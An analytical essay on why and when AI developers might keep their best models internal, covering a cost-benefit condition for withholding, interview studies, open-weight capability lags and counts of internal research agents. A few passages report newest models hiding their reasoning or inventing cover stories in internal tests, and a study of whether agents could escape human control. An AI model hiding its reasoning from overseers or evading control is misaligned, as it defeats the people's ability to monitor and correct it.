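Cheaper AI services can lead a developer to keep more of its computing power for itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm has 100,000 chips and can earn $4 an hour from customers on each. The 20,000 chips it gives to its best research projects produce work worth $10 an hour per chip, the next 20,000 produce $6, the next 20,000 $3, and any beyond that $1. The firm should use 40,000 chips for research and the rest to serve customers. If competition then pushes the price customers pay down to $2, it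 should use 60,000 for research.

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a former research scientist at a leading AI company suggested, more boldly, that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. This was a guess, and it compares computing with salaries rather than with what customers would pay. The ratio also can't hold for every chip, because a sensible firm runs its most useful experiments first.

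A shortage of chips alone is not a reason to keep a model private, because the firm could raise its price to reduce demand or sell a smaller model that is cheaper to run. A PhD student in the same study expected developers to train a large model, keep it, and distil it into the cheaper models they sell. The public would then always have a weaker model than the developer, even if the developer did not particularly want to hold anyone back.

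### When does withholding pay?

A firm should withhold a model for a time if the value of the lead it preserves, plus the value of the extra internal use, exceeds the sales and user feedback it gives up. In symbols, it should withhold when

L + I > S + F

L is the value of the lead that the firm would lose by releasing the system. I is the value of the research that the firm can do only because its chips aren't serving customers. It excludes other internal use, since a firm can release a model and still use it. S is the profit on the lost sales, and F is the value of what the firm would have learned from users, such as the faults they found.

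Suppose releasing the system would add $1 billion a month in profit and feedback, but would help rivals enough to shorten the firm's lead by two months. A four-month hold then costs $4 billion. If the firm has plenty of chips, I is zero, and the hold pays only if those two months of lead are worth more than $4 billion. If the hold frees chips for research worth $300 million a month, I is $1.2 billion, and the two months need to be worth only more than $2.8 billion.

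This calculation assumes that rivals have nothing left to learn from the model after four months. If a late release would still shorten the firm's lead by a month, waiting saves only one month of lead. Without any extra research, that month would have to be worth more than $4 billion to justify the wait. A rival may also release an equally good model in, say, the second month. The firm would then have little lead left to protect, but would keep losing $1 billion a month and perhaps some customers for good. In practice, the firm therefore decides every month whether to keep holding the model back.

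L is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on what kind of race the firm thinks it is in. In a memoryless race, a two-month head start brings only the discoveries the firm makes in those two months. If experience accumulates and only one firm can win the prize, the same two months could be worth the whole prize. Two executives with identical sales figures could therefore reasonably disagree about releasing a model if one expects AI to start improving itself soon and the other doesn't.

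Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* gives a commercial reason for a firm to keep its best models to itself. If one or two developers had a long lead, they could sell access at a high markup. If many developers were equally advanced, access would be cheap, and most of the profit would go to whoever built the best products or owned the computing power. The article says OpenAI and Anthropic are in between, with a narrow lead, and argues that their best move may be to keep their top models and use them to build products that competitors can't match with older models. In terms of the condition, S is falling because rivals are close, and L is at its most fragile.

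But if the lead is narrow and rivals will have an equally good model in four months, the firm has only four months to build a product and persuade customers to adopt it. The article concedes that hoarding would probably destroy the revenue companies earn from selling metered access to their models.

### What AI researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at a leading AI company. They asked whether companies would publicly deploy models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public deployment. The other six thought it would depend on the company or the government, or that companies would sell weaker versions.

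| Reason to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reason to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release would help competitors | 12 | The company needs revenue and investors | 10 |
| Research is a better use of scarce computing power | 10 | Governments would step in | 7 |
| Others might copy or misuse it | 6 | Some companies' culture or business model favours openness | 6 |
| | | Outsiders can find valuable uses that the developer can't | 4 |
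| | | The secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

One person could give reasons on both sides, so these are not votes. Most of the reasons correspond to terms in the condition. L and S are the opposing reasons in the first row, and I is the second reason for keeping the model internal. A startup founder thought secrecy was less likely than people think, because the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to do it. A researcher at a leading AI company made an argument close to Teece's, that the companies have "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world because they know so much less than it does about every field other than AI.

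The study is better evidence about reasons than about how common each view is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to be interviewed. None of the 25 was an executive at a leading AI company, so none of them would make the decision. The abstract also gives a higher count, 17 of the 25, for the looser claim that advanced coding or research abilities will increasingly be reserved for companies or governments. Someone who expected the public to get weaker versions could agree with that claim.

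### Safety, law and profit

The condition so far leaves out harm. A developer that fears what its model might do in other people's hands can add H, the cost it assigns to the extra harm from release, and withhold when

L + I + H > S + F

A government can also forbid the release, whether or not the firm would gain from it. Safety, law and profit can each lead a firm to keep a model private, but we would expect the firm to behave differently in each case.

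| Motive | When would the restriction end? | Whom would it keep out? | What would happen to internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | When safeguards are good enough | People who might misuse the model | The firm would limit it too |
| Law | When the government allows release | Whoever the rule names | It would depend on the rule |
| Profit | When rivals have equally good models | Competitors | The firm would use the model as much as it could |

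Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models mostly fits the safety motive. In March 2026, the company was privately warning American officials that its unreleased Mythos model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). It then restricted Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. On 9 June, less than eleven weeks after the Axios report, Anthropic released a slightly stronger model to the public as Fable 5 and gave Glasswing partners the same model with fewer safeguards as Mythos 5.

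The restriction therefore soon narrowed to the fields that worried Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the two models' abilities and risks, explains that when classifiers detect a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The company admitted that it had accepted imprecise classifiers in order to launch sooner, which a firm trying to hoard its model would have had no reason to do.

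Google's restriction of Gemini 4 Argon also looks more like a delay than hoarding, since the company planned to add paying customers after more safety tests. GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the decision to those tests. OpenAI had prepared to launch the model at its developer conference, so until late in the process it evidently thought selling the model was worth more than keeping it. New information about H explains the reversal better than a sudden change in the value of secrecy.

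Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June to comply with American export controls. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software company Bike4Mind, dates the suspension to 12 June, three days after the launch. The government's controls stopped Anthropic from selling the models, although several researchers in the interview study had expected governments to prevent hoarding.

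### The limits on AI development

Fable 5 also came with safeguards against requests that would speed up the development of leading AI models, such as help with designing AI chips or building the systems that train a large model. Anthropic said it was worried about accelerating other developers whose models pose similar risks but who lack adequate safeguards. In the original version of the safeguards, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, the model would become less effective at this work, and Anthropic did not plan to tell users when this happened.

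Many researchers were furious. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the policy "shockingly hostile". The article inferred that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models. Critics also feared the policy would harm academic research. Anthropic apologised within days and, as Willison reported, began telling users whenever it passed a request to Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the new model scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8, apparently on benchmarks, which gives a rough idea of how much performance users lose when their requests are passed on.

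Both safety and profit give a firm reason to impose this restriction, because it keeps out competitors. Anthropic noted in the system card that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and it called the original measures "competitive use safeguards" in a heading. Its own staff used Mythos 5 extensively before the release. A company that cared only about its lead could have written the same rule, though none of this shows that the safety reason was insincere.

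It is less clear whether Fable 5.1, the current public model, has limits on AI development that Mythos 5.1 lacks, as Xataka's account implies. The summary and introduction of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these later models name biology and cybersecurity as the areas where Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards. Anthropic's launch page, *Made with Fable 5.1*, says the Mythos safeguards are designed to support cybersecurity and the life sciences. Neither description mentions AI development. Anthropic may apply the limits to both models, to Fable 5.1 alone, or to neither, so there isn't good evidence that a trusted partner can use Mythos 5.1 to build a rival model.

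Even a sincere safety measure can give a few organisations a research lead. Anthropic has said it wants to bring Fable 5's abilities to as many users as possible, as quickly as possible. But after improving the biology safeguards, it acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because the safeguards still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a different model, Opus 5. Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards that Fable 5 had at its release. Vetted researchers can apply for the stronger version, but everyone else is behind in a field where patents make discoveries especially profitable.

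### The pull of revenue

Mills reported that by November, employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere were debating whether to go beyond delaying releases and reserve future leading models for internal use. Her sources said that the newest models had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for it. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

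Many of these employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety by releasing the models. The hoarding argument assumes the opposite, that the profit motive leads companies to keep their models private. The employees' fears are only indirect evidence of what the executives intend, and people who worry about safety may have been more willing to talk to a reporter. But if the companies were eager to hoard their models for profit, at least some employees would probably have complained about that instead.

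Safety also doesn't easily justify unlimited internal use. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, and unreleased models were behind the July hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's delay set back its own research as well as its customers, which the profit motive would not explain.

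Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has rejected keeping the company's best AI to itself. Big Technology quotes him as saying, "I want to put that in everyone's hands," and calling the concentration of power "a terrifying thing". Such statements are easy to make, but OpenAI's offer of free access to 100,000 scientists and mathematicians is consistent with them. Neither his statements nor the offer commits the company to releasing its newest model at any particular time.

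The need for money is probably a stronger constraint than any promise. Anthropic is now a listed company, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, citing Yahoo Finance, says its shares fell below their offering price for the first time in premarket trading on the morning Mills's report appeared. Shareholders will want to know why a company is giving up revenue, and that will be harder to justify if a rival releases its system.

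However, companies can earn money from a model without releasing it to the public. Claude Security, which scans software for weaknesses and suggests repairs for people to review, runs on Mythos 5.1. Any customer of Anthropic's enterprise service can buy the scans, but only vetted users can prompt the model themselves. Products like this reduce the sales a firm loses by withholding a model. In the earlier illustration, if they brought in $600 million of the $1 billion a month, a four-month hold would cost $1.6 billion instead of $4 billion, and each of the two months of lead would need to be worth only $800 million. A developer whose products sell well can therefore afford to keep the model private for longer.

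## How large is the gap now, and how does it close?

A developer gains little by holding a model back if outsiders have an equally good one a month later. Outsiders first wait for a model as good as the internal one to become available through a public service, and then for someone to release an open-weight model that matches it. The second delay is much easier to measure, because anyone can test both the public service and the open-weight model.

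### From public service to open weights

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared when closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, and open-weight models reached the same scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since January 2023, open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 points (0 to 14). The lag varied widely between models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

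Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a slightly different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. By Epoch's rough conversion between points and task length, the best open-weight models could manage tasks about a third as long as the best closed models. The rise from three months to four may be due to chance, since four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval.

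The newer lag and gap seem inconsistent. The best models have been gaining about 15 points a year, so a gain of 8 points should take 6.4 months.

The difference comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch measures their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from its benchmark results and recalculating every score (bootstrapping). An open-weight model counts as level with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, so its main score can be a few points lower. The 8-point gap is the difference between two main scores and makes no such allowance. When Epoch required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months, which is close to what the pace implies.

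The choice of rule matters for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier in November 2025, scored 153.5, so by the strict rule Kimi K2.6 had not caught up. But the two models' margins of error overlap so much that the lenient rule probably treats them as level.

After four months it is no longer clear that the closed model is better, and after six the open-weight model is probably at least as good. Six months is the safer figure for judging whether outsiders can do the same work. Epoch thinks its method may still understate the gap, partly because closed developers don't always release their best models.

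### Different tests, different lags

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, its own benchmark results suggested that the gap had nearly closed. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of 35 tests. The commentator scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work and none was a serious mathematics test. He put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the best American models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that heavily weights agent work and short coding tasks. On a preliminary ECI score, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. For outsiders, the gap to the best closed models was therefore much smaller in building software than in proving theorems.

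All these lags measure the age of the closed model that an open-weight model now matches. A research group deciding whether to wait for open weights needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. The two periods are equal only if open and closed models improve at the same steady pace. If the leading closed model has just made a large jump, the wait will be longer than these lags suggest.

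Mythos Preview was such a jump. scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161 and extended the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai. On the central projections, they would match it at the end of December 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic announced it, with a plausible range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. The estimate is rough because he had to convert it from a score on Anthropic's own version of the index, the only one Anthropic had published.

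Outside testers have measured the lag most carefully in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI had earlier found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

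But every closed model that AISI matched with an open-weight one came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps, and that the result doesn't apply to other abilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models.

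In August, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, appeared to have closed the gap on one test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known software weaknesses, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai at first gave it only to selected security partners, so developers of open-weight models sometimes restrict access too. In October, Epoch AI combined several cyber tests and found that GLM-5.3 was where the best closed models had been six to seven months before, according to *Open-weight models*, its running list of work on the subject. In late November the list had no newer figure for overall capability, but in September Epoch had also found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

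There is no clear trend in these estimates. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag rose from about three months to four, while AISI's estimate for cybersecurity fell. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, put the overall lag at four to eight months and said it had narrowed over two years. Epoch also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That is longer than the open-weight lag partly because Meta's Llama models were open-weight but American.

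Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024, so the same lag in time now means a capability gap nearly twice as large. But none of these measurements looks like a steadily growing lag, which a runaway leader would produce.

### From internal system to public service

Outsiders have only a few dates for the first step. The table lists systems that people outside the company knew about before release, with the earliest date on which each is known to have existed.

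| System | Known to exist | Comparable public model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 20 December 2024 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Almost 4 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | July 2025 | No clear match date | Months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 3.5 months |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 8 May 2026 | No clear match date | Unknown |
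| OpenAI's Astra | August 2026 | Astra, early September 2026 | About a month or less |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | 14 August 2026 | No clear match date | Unknown |

Only o3 and Mythos Preview allow a reasonably good measurement of the gap. scaling01 dates Mythos Preview from when Anthropic's staff could first use it, according to the company's system card, though he notes that they may have had an earlier version. Fable 5 reached a similar ECI score, 160, but its safeguards and the June suspension made it only a partial match.

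OpenAI's olympiad model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Acharya and Delaney wrote that OpenAI would not release the olympiad model for months. When a public model caught up depends on whether catching up means winning the same medal or being as good at mathematics in general.

Astra's short delay reflects when OpenAI chose to talk about the model more than when OpenAI finished it. A company can use a model for months before telling anyone, so for most of the systems in the table, the true delay could be longer than the one outsiders can measure, but not shorter.

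The measured delays are also biased downward because they exclude models that are never released. Model 2 may stay internal for good, and there may be other systems that no outsider has heard of, so the public frontier understates the private one. A smaller bias makes the gap look larger, because companies like to announce their most impressive results, and a model that wins an olympiad medal may be no better than public models at anything else.

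METR has probably had the best outside view of companies' internal models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for a study of whether agents could escape human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that companies could remove non-public information about themselves, or leave the study without anyone being told. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities. The report has no public figure for how far the internal models were ahead of public ones.

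People who rely on open weights are roughly 7.5 to 10 months behind the best internal systems, if a comparable public service takes 3.5 to four months to appear and open weights take another four to six. At 15 points a year, that is about 9 to 12 points. Mythos Preview is at the upper end of this range, because the projected matches in late December would come ten months after Anthropic's staff got the model. Another developer with its own internal system may be much closer to the best internal systems.

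The gap can seem to shrink when developers hold back their best models for longer. Suppose open-weight models are always ten months behind the best internal systems. If developers release those systems after four months, open-weight models are six months behind the best public models. If developers wait seven months, that lag falls to three months, although open-weight models are no closer to the internal systems. scaling01 suspected that this explained much of Kimi K3's apparent success in July, because he thought OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back larger models.

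### How followers keep up with less computing power

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet the best open-weight models, most of which come from Chinese companies, are only months behind.

Epoch's estimates of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, roughly indicate how much less compute a follower needs to reach a given level. OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, which scored 150.0 on the ECI in August 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 less than six months later. Kimi K2.5 thus came within 2 points of GPT-5 with about one-eleventh of the compute. Similarly, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its earlier R1 model with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI may have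 used for o1. Both OpenAI figures are speculative, and open-weight models may be less capable than their benchmark scores suggest. The comparison also leaves out the cost of experiments, on which MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more than on their final training runs.

Computing power still matters even after a tenfold saving within months, because the saving only gets the follower to where the leader was, while the leader uses its larger budget to go further. Epoch AI therefore asks whether each way of catching up helps the follower more than the leader. If both can use the same method, the leader's advantage in computing power is unchanged.

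#### Distillation

Distillation helps followers the most, because only they have a stronger model to learn from. In the clearest experiment, DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.1%, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8%, so a much smaller model can't learn everything this way. Epoch thinks this kind of training cuts the computing power needed several-fold on science questions, and a hundredfold or more on some mathematics tests. Across a broad range of abilities, it guesses, with low confidence, that the saving is several-fold but less than tenfold.

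American developers say that competitors are distilling their models on a large scale. Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. According to Epoch, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. OpenAI reported its own case around the start of October. By July, American companies were asking Washington to regulate the practice, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders don't know how much of the Chinese models' progress came from distillation.

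Distillation can't fully explain how followers catch up. Reasoning models learn a great deal by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and followers still have to build and run that training themselves. A model also can't learn from answers that its teacher model refuses to give. This might be one reason Kimi K3 is weak at hacking, which The Decoder suggests could be a result of distillation.

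#### Published papers

Published research is open to everyone, so followers don't have to find out for themselves what works. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited information. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, and other Chinese developers began releasing theirs too. By November 2026, a follower could start from a finished open-weight model instead of a paper, as Cognition did with its coding model.

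The leaders read these papers too, so a better training method from DeepSeek can help OpenAI, which has more chips to use it on. Epoch AI adds that some methods save more computing power in larger training runs, so they help the leader more even when a follower invents them.

#### Staff moves

People who change jobs bring their knowledge of what worked and what failed. Some OpenAI researchers have gone to Mistral, a smaller French company, but people also move the other way, and the richest developers can outbid everyone else. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

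Meta's 2025 hiring spree for its Superintelligence Labs is the closest thing to a test of whether hiring can close the gap. In April 2025, Meta's best new model was almost 10 ECI points behind OpenAI's o1. A year later, its Muse Spark model was under 3 points behind the best public model. Meta also has enormous computing power, so hiring can't explain all of the improvement, and a company with less money could not have copied the strategy.

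#### Theft

By stealing the weights, a follower would get even a model that nobody outside the developer can use. Acharya and Delaney describe internal models as the "crown jewels" that adversaries want to steal, but they name no case in which it happened. A company might not notice or disclose a theft, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. The thief would also need enough chips to run the model, and the stolen copy would become outdated as the developer built better models.

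#### Independent rediscovery

A follower can also work out an advance for itself, which is easier once it knows the advance is possible. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon broke after the first runner did. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later and scored higher than the preview, though about 3 points lower than the full o1.

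Training time limits how fast followers can catch up. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would have to train a model with it, which might take three months. The measured lags of four to six months therefore leave little time to work out what the leader did. Some followers probably start before the leader's release because they are already working on the same idea.

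#### Falling compute needs

Every year, better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 cost about $15 a task and GLM-5.2 about $6 on cyber tasks that both models always solved. These are advertised prices, so they reflect profit margins as well as computing costs.

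The leader also benefits from better methods, so falling compute needs don't close the capability gap by themselves. But a research problem doesn't get harder over time, so a model that trails the leader can still solve it later. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on unpatched versions for about $1,000 each, even though it was at least six months behind the best closed models on cyber tests.

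### What withholding cuts off

Keeping a model internal has very different effects on the six routes.

| Route | Effect of withholding the model |
|---|---|
| Distillation | Stops it for that model, but rivals can still use older public ones |
| Published papers | None, unless the firm also stops publishing |
| Staff moves | None |
| Theft | Doesn't stop it, and makes a stolen copy more valuable |
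| Independent rediscovery | Little, if the firm announces what the model can do |
| Falling compute needs | None |

So withholding mainly stops distillation, but that could make a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power and that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. Without distillation, the follower would take about 25 months to reach the leader's present level. If distillation also cuts the requirement to a fifth, the follower needs only twice the computing power it has, and better methods make up the difference in less than eight months.

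Withholding a model would not move a real follower all the way from eight months to 25, because the developer usually keeps selling access to other models. A follower that distils last year's public model still gets much of the saving, and it gets more if the developer also sells a smaller version of the private model. To prevent distillation completely, the developer would have to stop selling access to any model whose answers a rival could learn from, and it would then lose most of its revenue.

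## Can one firm's research agents outpace all outside users?

Outside users whose models are several months behind a developer's could still produce more results in total, because they far outnumber the developer's staff. But each of its researchers can run many agents at once, and the company can assign all of those agents to the same problem.

### How many agents are at work

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* calls it the company's most-used platform, which implies there are others, so the company's total is probably higher.

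OpenAI instead reports agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of continuous work by one agent. In June its agents worked fewer hours than its human researchers, but by September they worked 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A later Russian-language report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. That is about 46 hours of agent work, or nearly two agents running around the clock for each researcher. By mid-October more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

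At that rate OpenAI would need about 16,000 researchers to keep 30,000 agents running, and it presumably has far fewer. But this doesn't show that Anthropic has more agents at work. Anthropic's count includes engineering, and some of its 30,000 agents may be waiting for an experiment to finish, whereas OpenAI counts only continuous work.

An agent-workday is also worth much less than a day of a researcher's time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents could complete 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If the alternative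 was no agents at all, 60 people with agents are as productive as 100 without, so the agents add two-thirds of a day's work to each researcher's day. Spread over 5.7 agent-workdays, that makes each one worth about an eighth of a human workday. This is a rough calculation from people's opinions, but it suggests that 30,000 agents should not be counted as 30,000 researchers.

Transformer reported that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal code rose a hundredfold. That can't happen again, because a share that started at even 0.5% would already have reached 50%. Further growth has to come mostly from more chips or from models that need less computing power.

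Data on outside use are much poorer. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, but most of them are surely not doing research. Public software projects give a narrower measure. In the week of 17 August 2026, Amplifying (2026), a research site that tracks coding agents, counted 514,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) marked as coming from Anthropic's Claude Code and 172,000 from OpenAI's Codex. The Claude figure was 7,700 a week the previous September. The 514,000 is a minimum, because one common way of merging changes removes the mark. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) puts Claude Code's output at 2.6 million public commits (saved changes) a week, or 4.5% of all those on the code-hosting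 site GitHub.

These numbers measure finished work rather than running agents. They leave out private code, and most of the changes have nothing to do with research. Computing power would be a better measure, and outside users seem to have more of it for now. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 newsletter titled "Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)".

The published figures don't show how many agents customers run, how many of those do research, or how much computing power an internal agent uses compared with an external one. They also don't separate internal agents that work on open scientific problems from those that maintain the company's own software. Nobody outside the companies can therefore calculate the ratio of internal to external research agents, which matters most here.

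### When agents repeat each other's work

Ten thousand agents don't produce ten thousand times as much as one agent, because some of them will find the same thing. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones allowed for this in a model of economic growth by raising the number of researchers to a power, which is below one if they duplicate each other's work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply his model to AI research. For a single pool of N agents of quality q, a simplified version is

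output = q × N^λ

An agent of quality 2 produces twice as much as an agent of quality 1 when each works alone. If λ = 1, there is no duplication and doubling the number of agents doubles output. If λ = 0.5, a firm needs four times as many agents to double its output.

Suppose λ is 0.5, and one firm has 30,000 agents of quality 2 while outsiders have a million of quality 1. All these numbers are invented except the 30,000. If each side works as a single pool, the firm produces 2 × √30,000, or about 346, and the outsiders produce √1,000,000, or 1,000. But outsiders don't usually work as one pool. If they form a thousand groups of a thousand agents, each working on its own problem, each group produces √1,000, or about 31.6, and together they produce about 31,600.

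The outsiders now seem to be about 90 times as productive as the firm, mostly because the calculation assumes that the firm works on only one problem. If the firm also divides its agents among a thousand problems, it has 30 agents on each and produces 1,000 × 2 × √30, or about 11,000. The outsiders are then ahead by a factor of 2.9, the same as when each side worked as a single pool.

| Who | How they divide the work | Output |
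|---|---|---|
| Firm, 30,000 agents of quality 2 | One pool | 346 |
| Firm, 30,000 agents of quality 2 | 1,000 distinct problems | About 11,000 |
| Outsiders, 1,000,000 agents of quality 1 | One pool | 1,000 |
| Outsiders, 1,000,000 agents of quality 1 | 10 distinct problems | About 3,200 |
| Outsiders, 1,000,000 agents of quality 1 | 1,000 distinct problems | About 31,600 |

Outsiders also lose most of their advantage if they all chase the same few famous problems. If a thousand groups choose among only ten problems without knowing what the others are doing, their total output is about 3,200, which is less than the firm produces if it spreads its agents widely. Outsiders have nobody to assign problems centrally, as a firm can for its agents.

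If both sides are equally spread out, the firm matches the outsiders when its advantage in quality equals their advantage in numbers raised to the power λ. The outsiders have 33 times as many agents, so if λ is 0.5, the firm's agents must be 5.8 times as good. If agents duplicate each other so heavily that λ is 0.2, the firm's agents only need to be twice as good. Anything that makes additional agents less useful therefore helps a firm with a better private model relative to outsiders.

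Besides duplication, Cunningham and colleagues discuss bottlenecks that can make agents less useful, such as too few people to direct them or too few chips to run their experiments. These bottlenecks matter more in AI research than in mathematics, where an agent can often work on a proof with little more than the computing power it runs on.

### Problems that numbers can't solve

The formula treats two weak agents as a substitute for one strong agent. On a hard problem they may be nothing of the kind. Suppose that a private model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a public model has a 0.001% chance. The probability of at least one success in n independent attempts, each with probability p, is

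1 − (1 − p)^n

The private model has a 95% chance of solving the problem in 300 attempts, while the public model has a chance of under 10% in 10,000 attempts. Each attempt with the public model is a thousandth as likely to work, so outsiders would need about 300,000 attempts to reach 95%.

Even this may overstate how much large numbers help, because attempts by the same model are rarely independent. If a model misses an idea on one attempt, it will probably miss it on the next. Suppose a model can solve one problem in ten, with a 10% chance of success per attempt, and can never solve the other nine. Its average chance per attempt is still 1%, but at least one of 300 attempts at a randomly chosen problem now succeeds about 10% of the time instead of 95%.

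Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various 2025 models on FrontierMath. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimates that with more runs, this share would level off below 70%. The problems have known answers, so solving them is not research, and the estimate applies only to models of that period. Still, it suggests that for more than 30% of the problems, outside users of those models would have done better to wait for a new model than to keep trying.

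### Sixty-eight open problems on equal budgets

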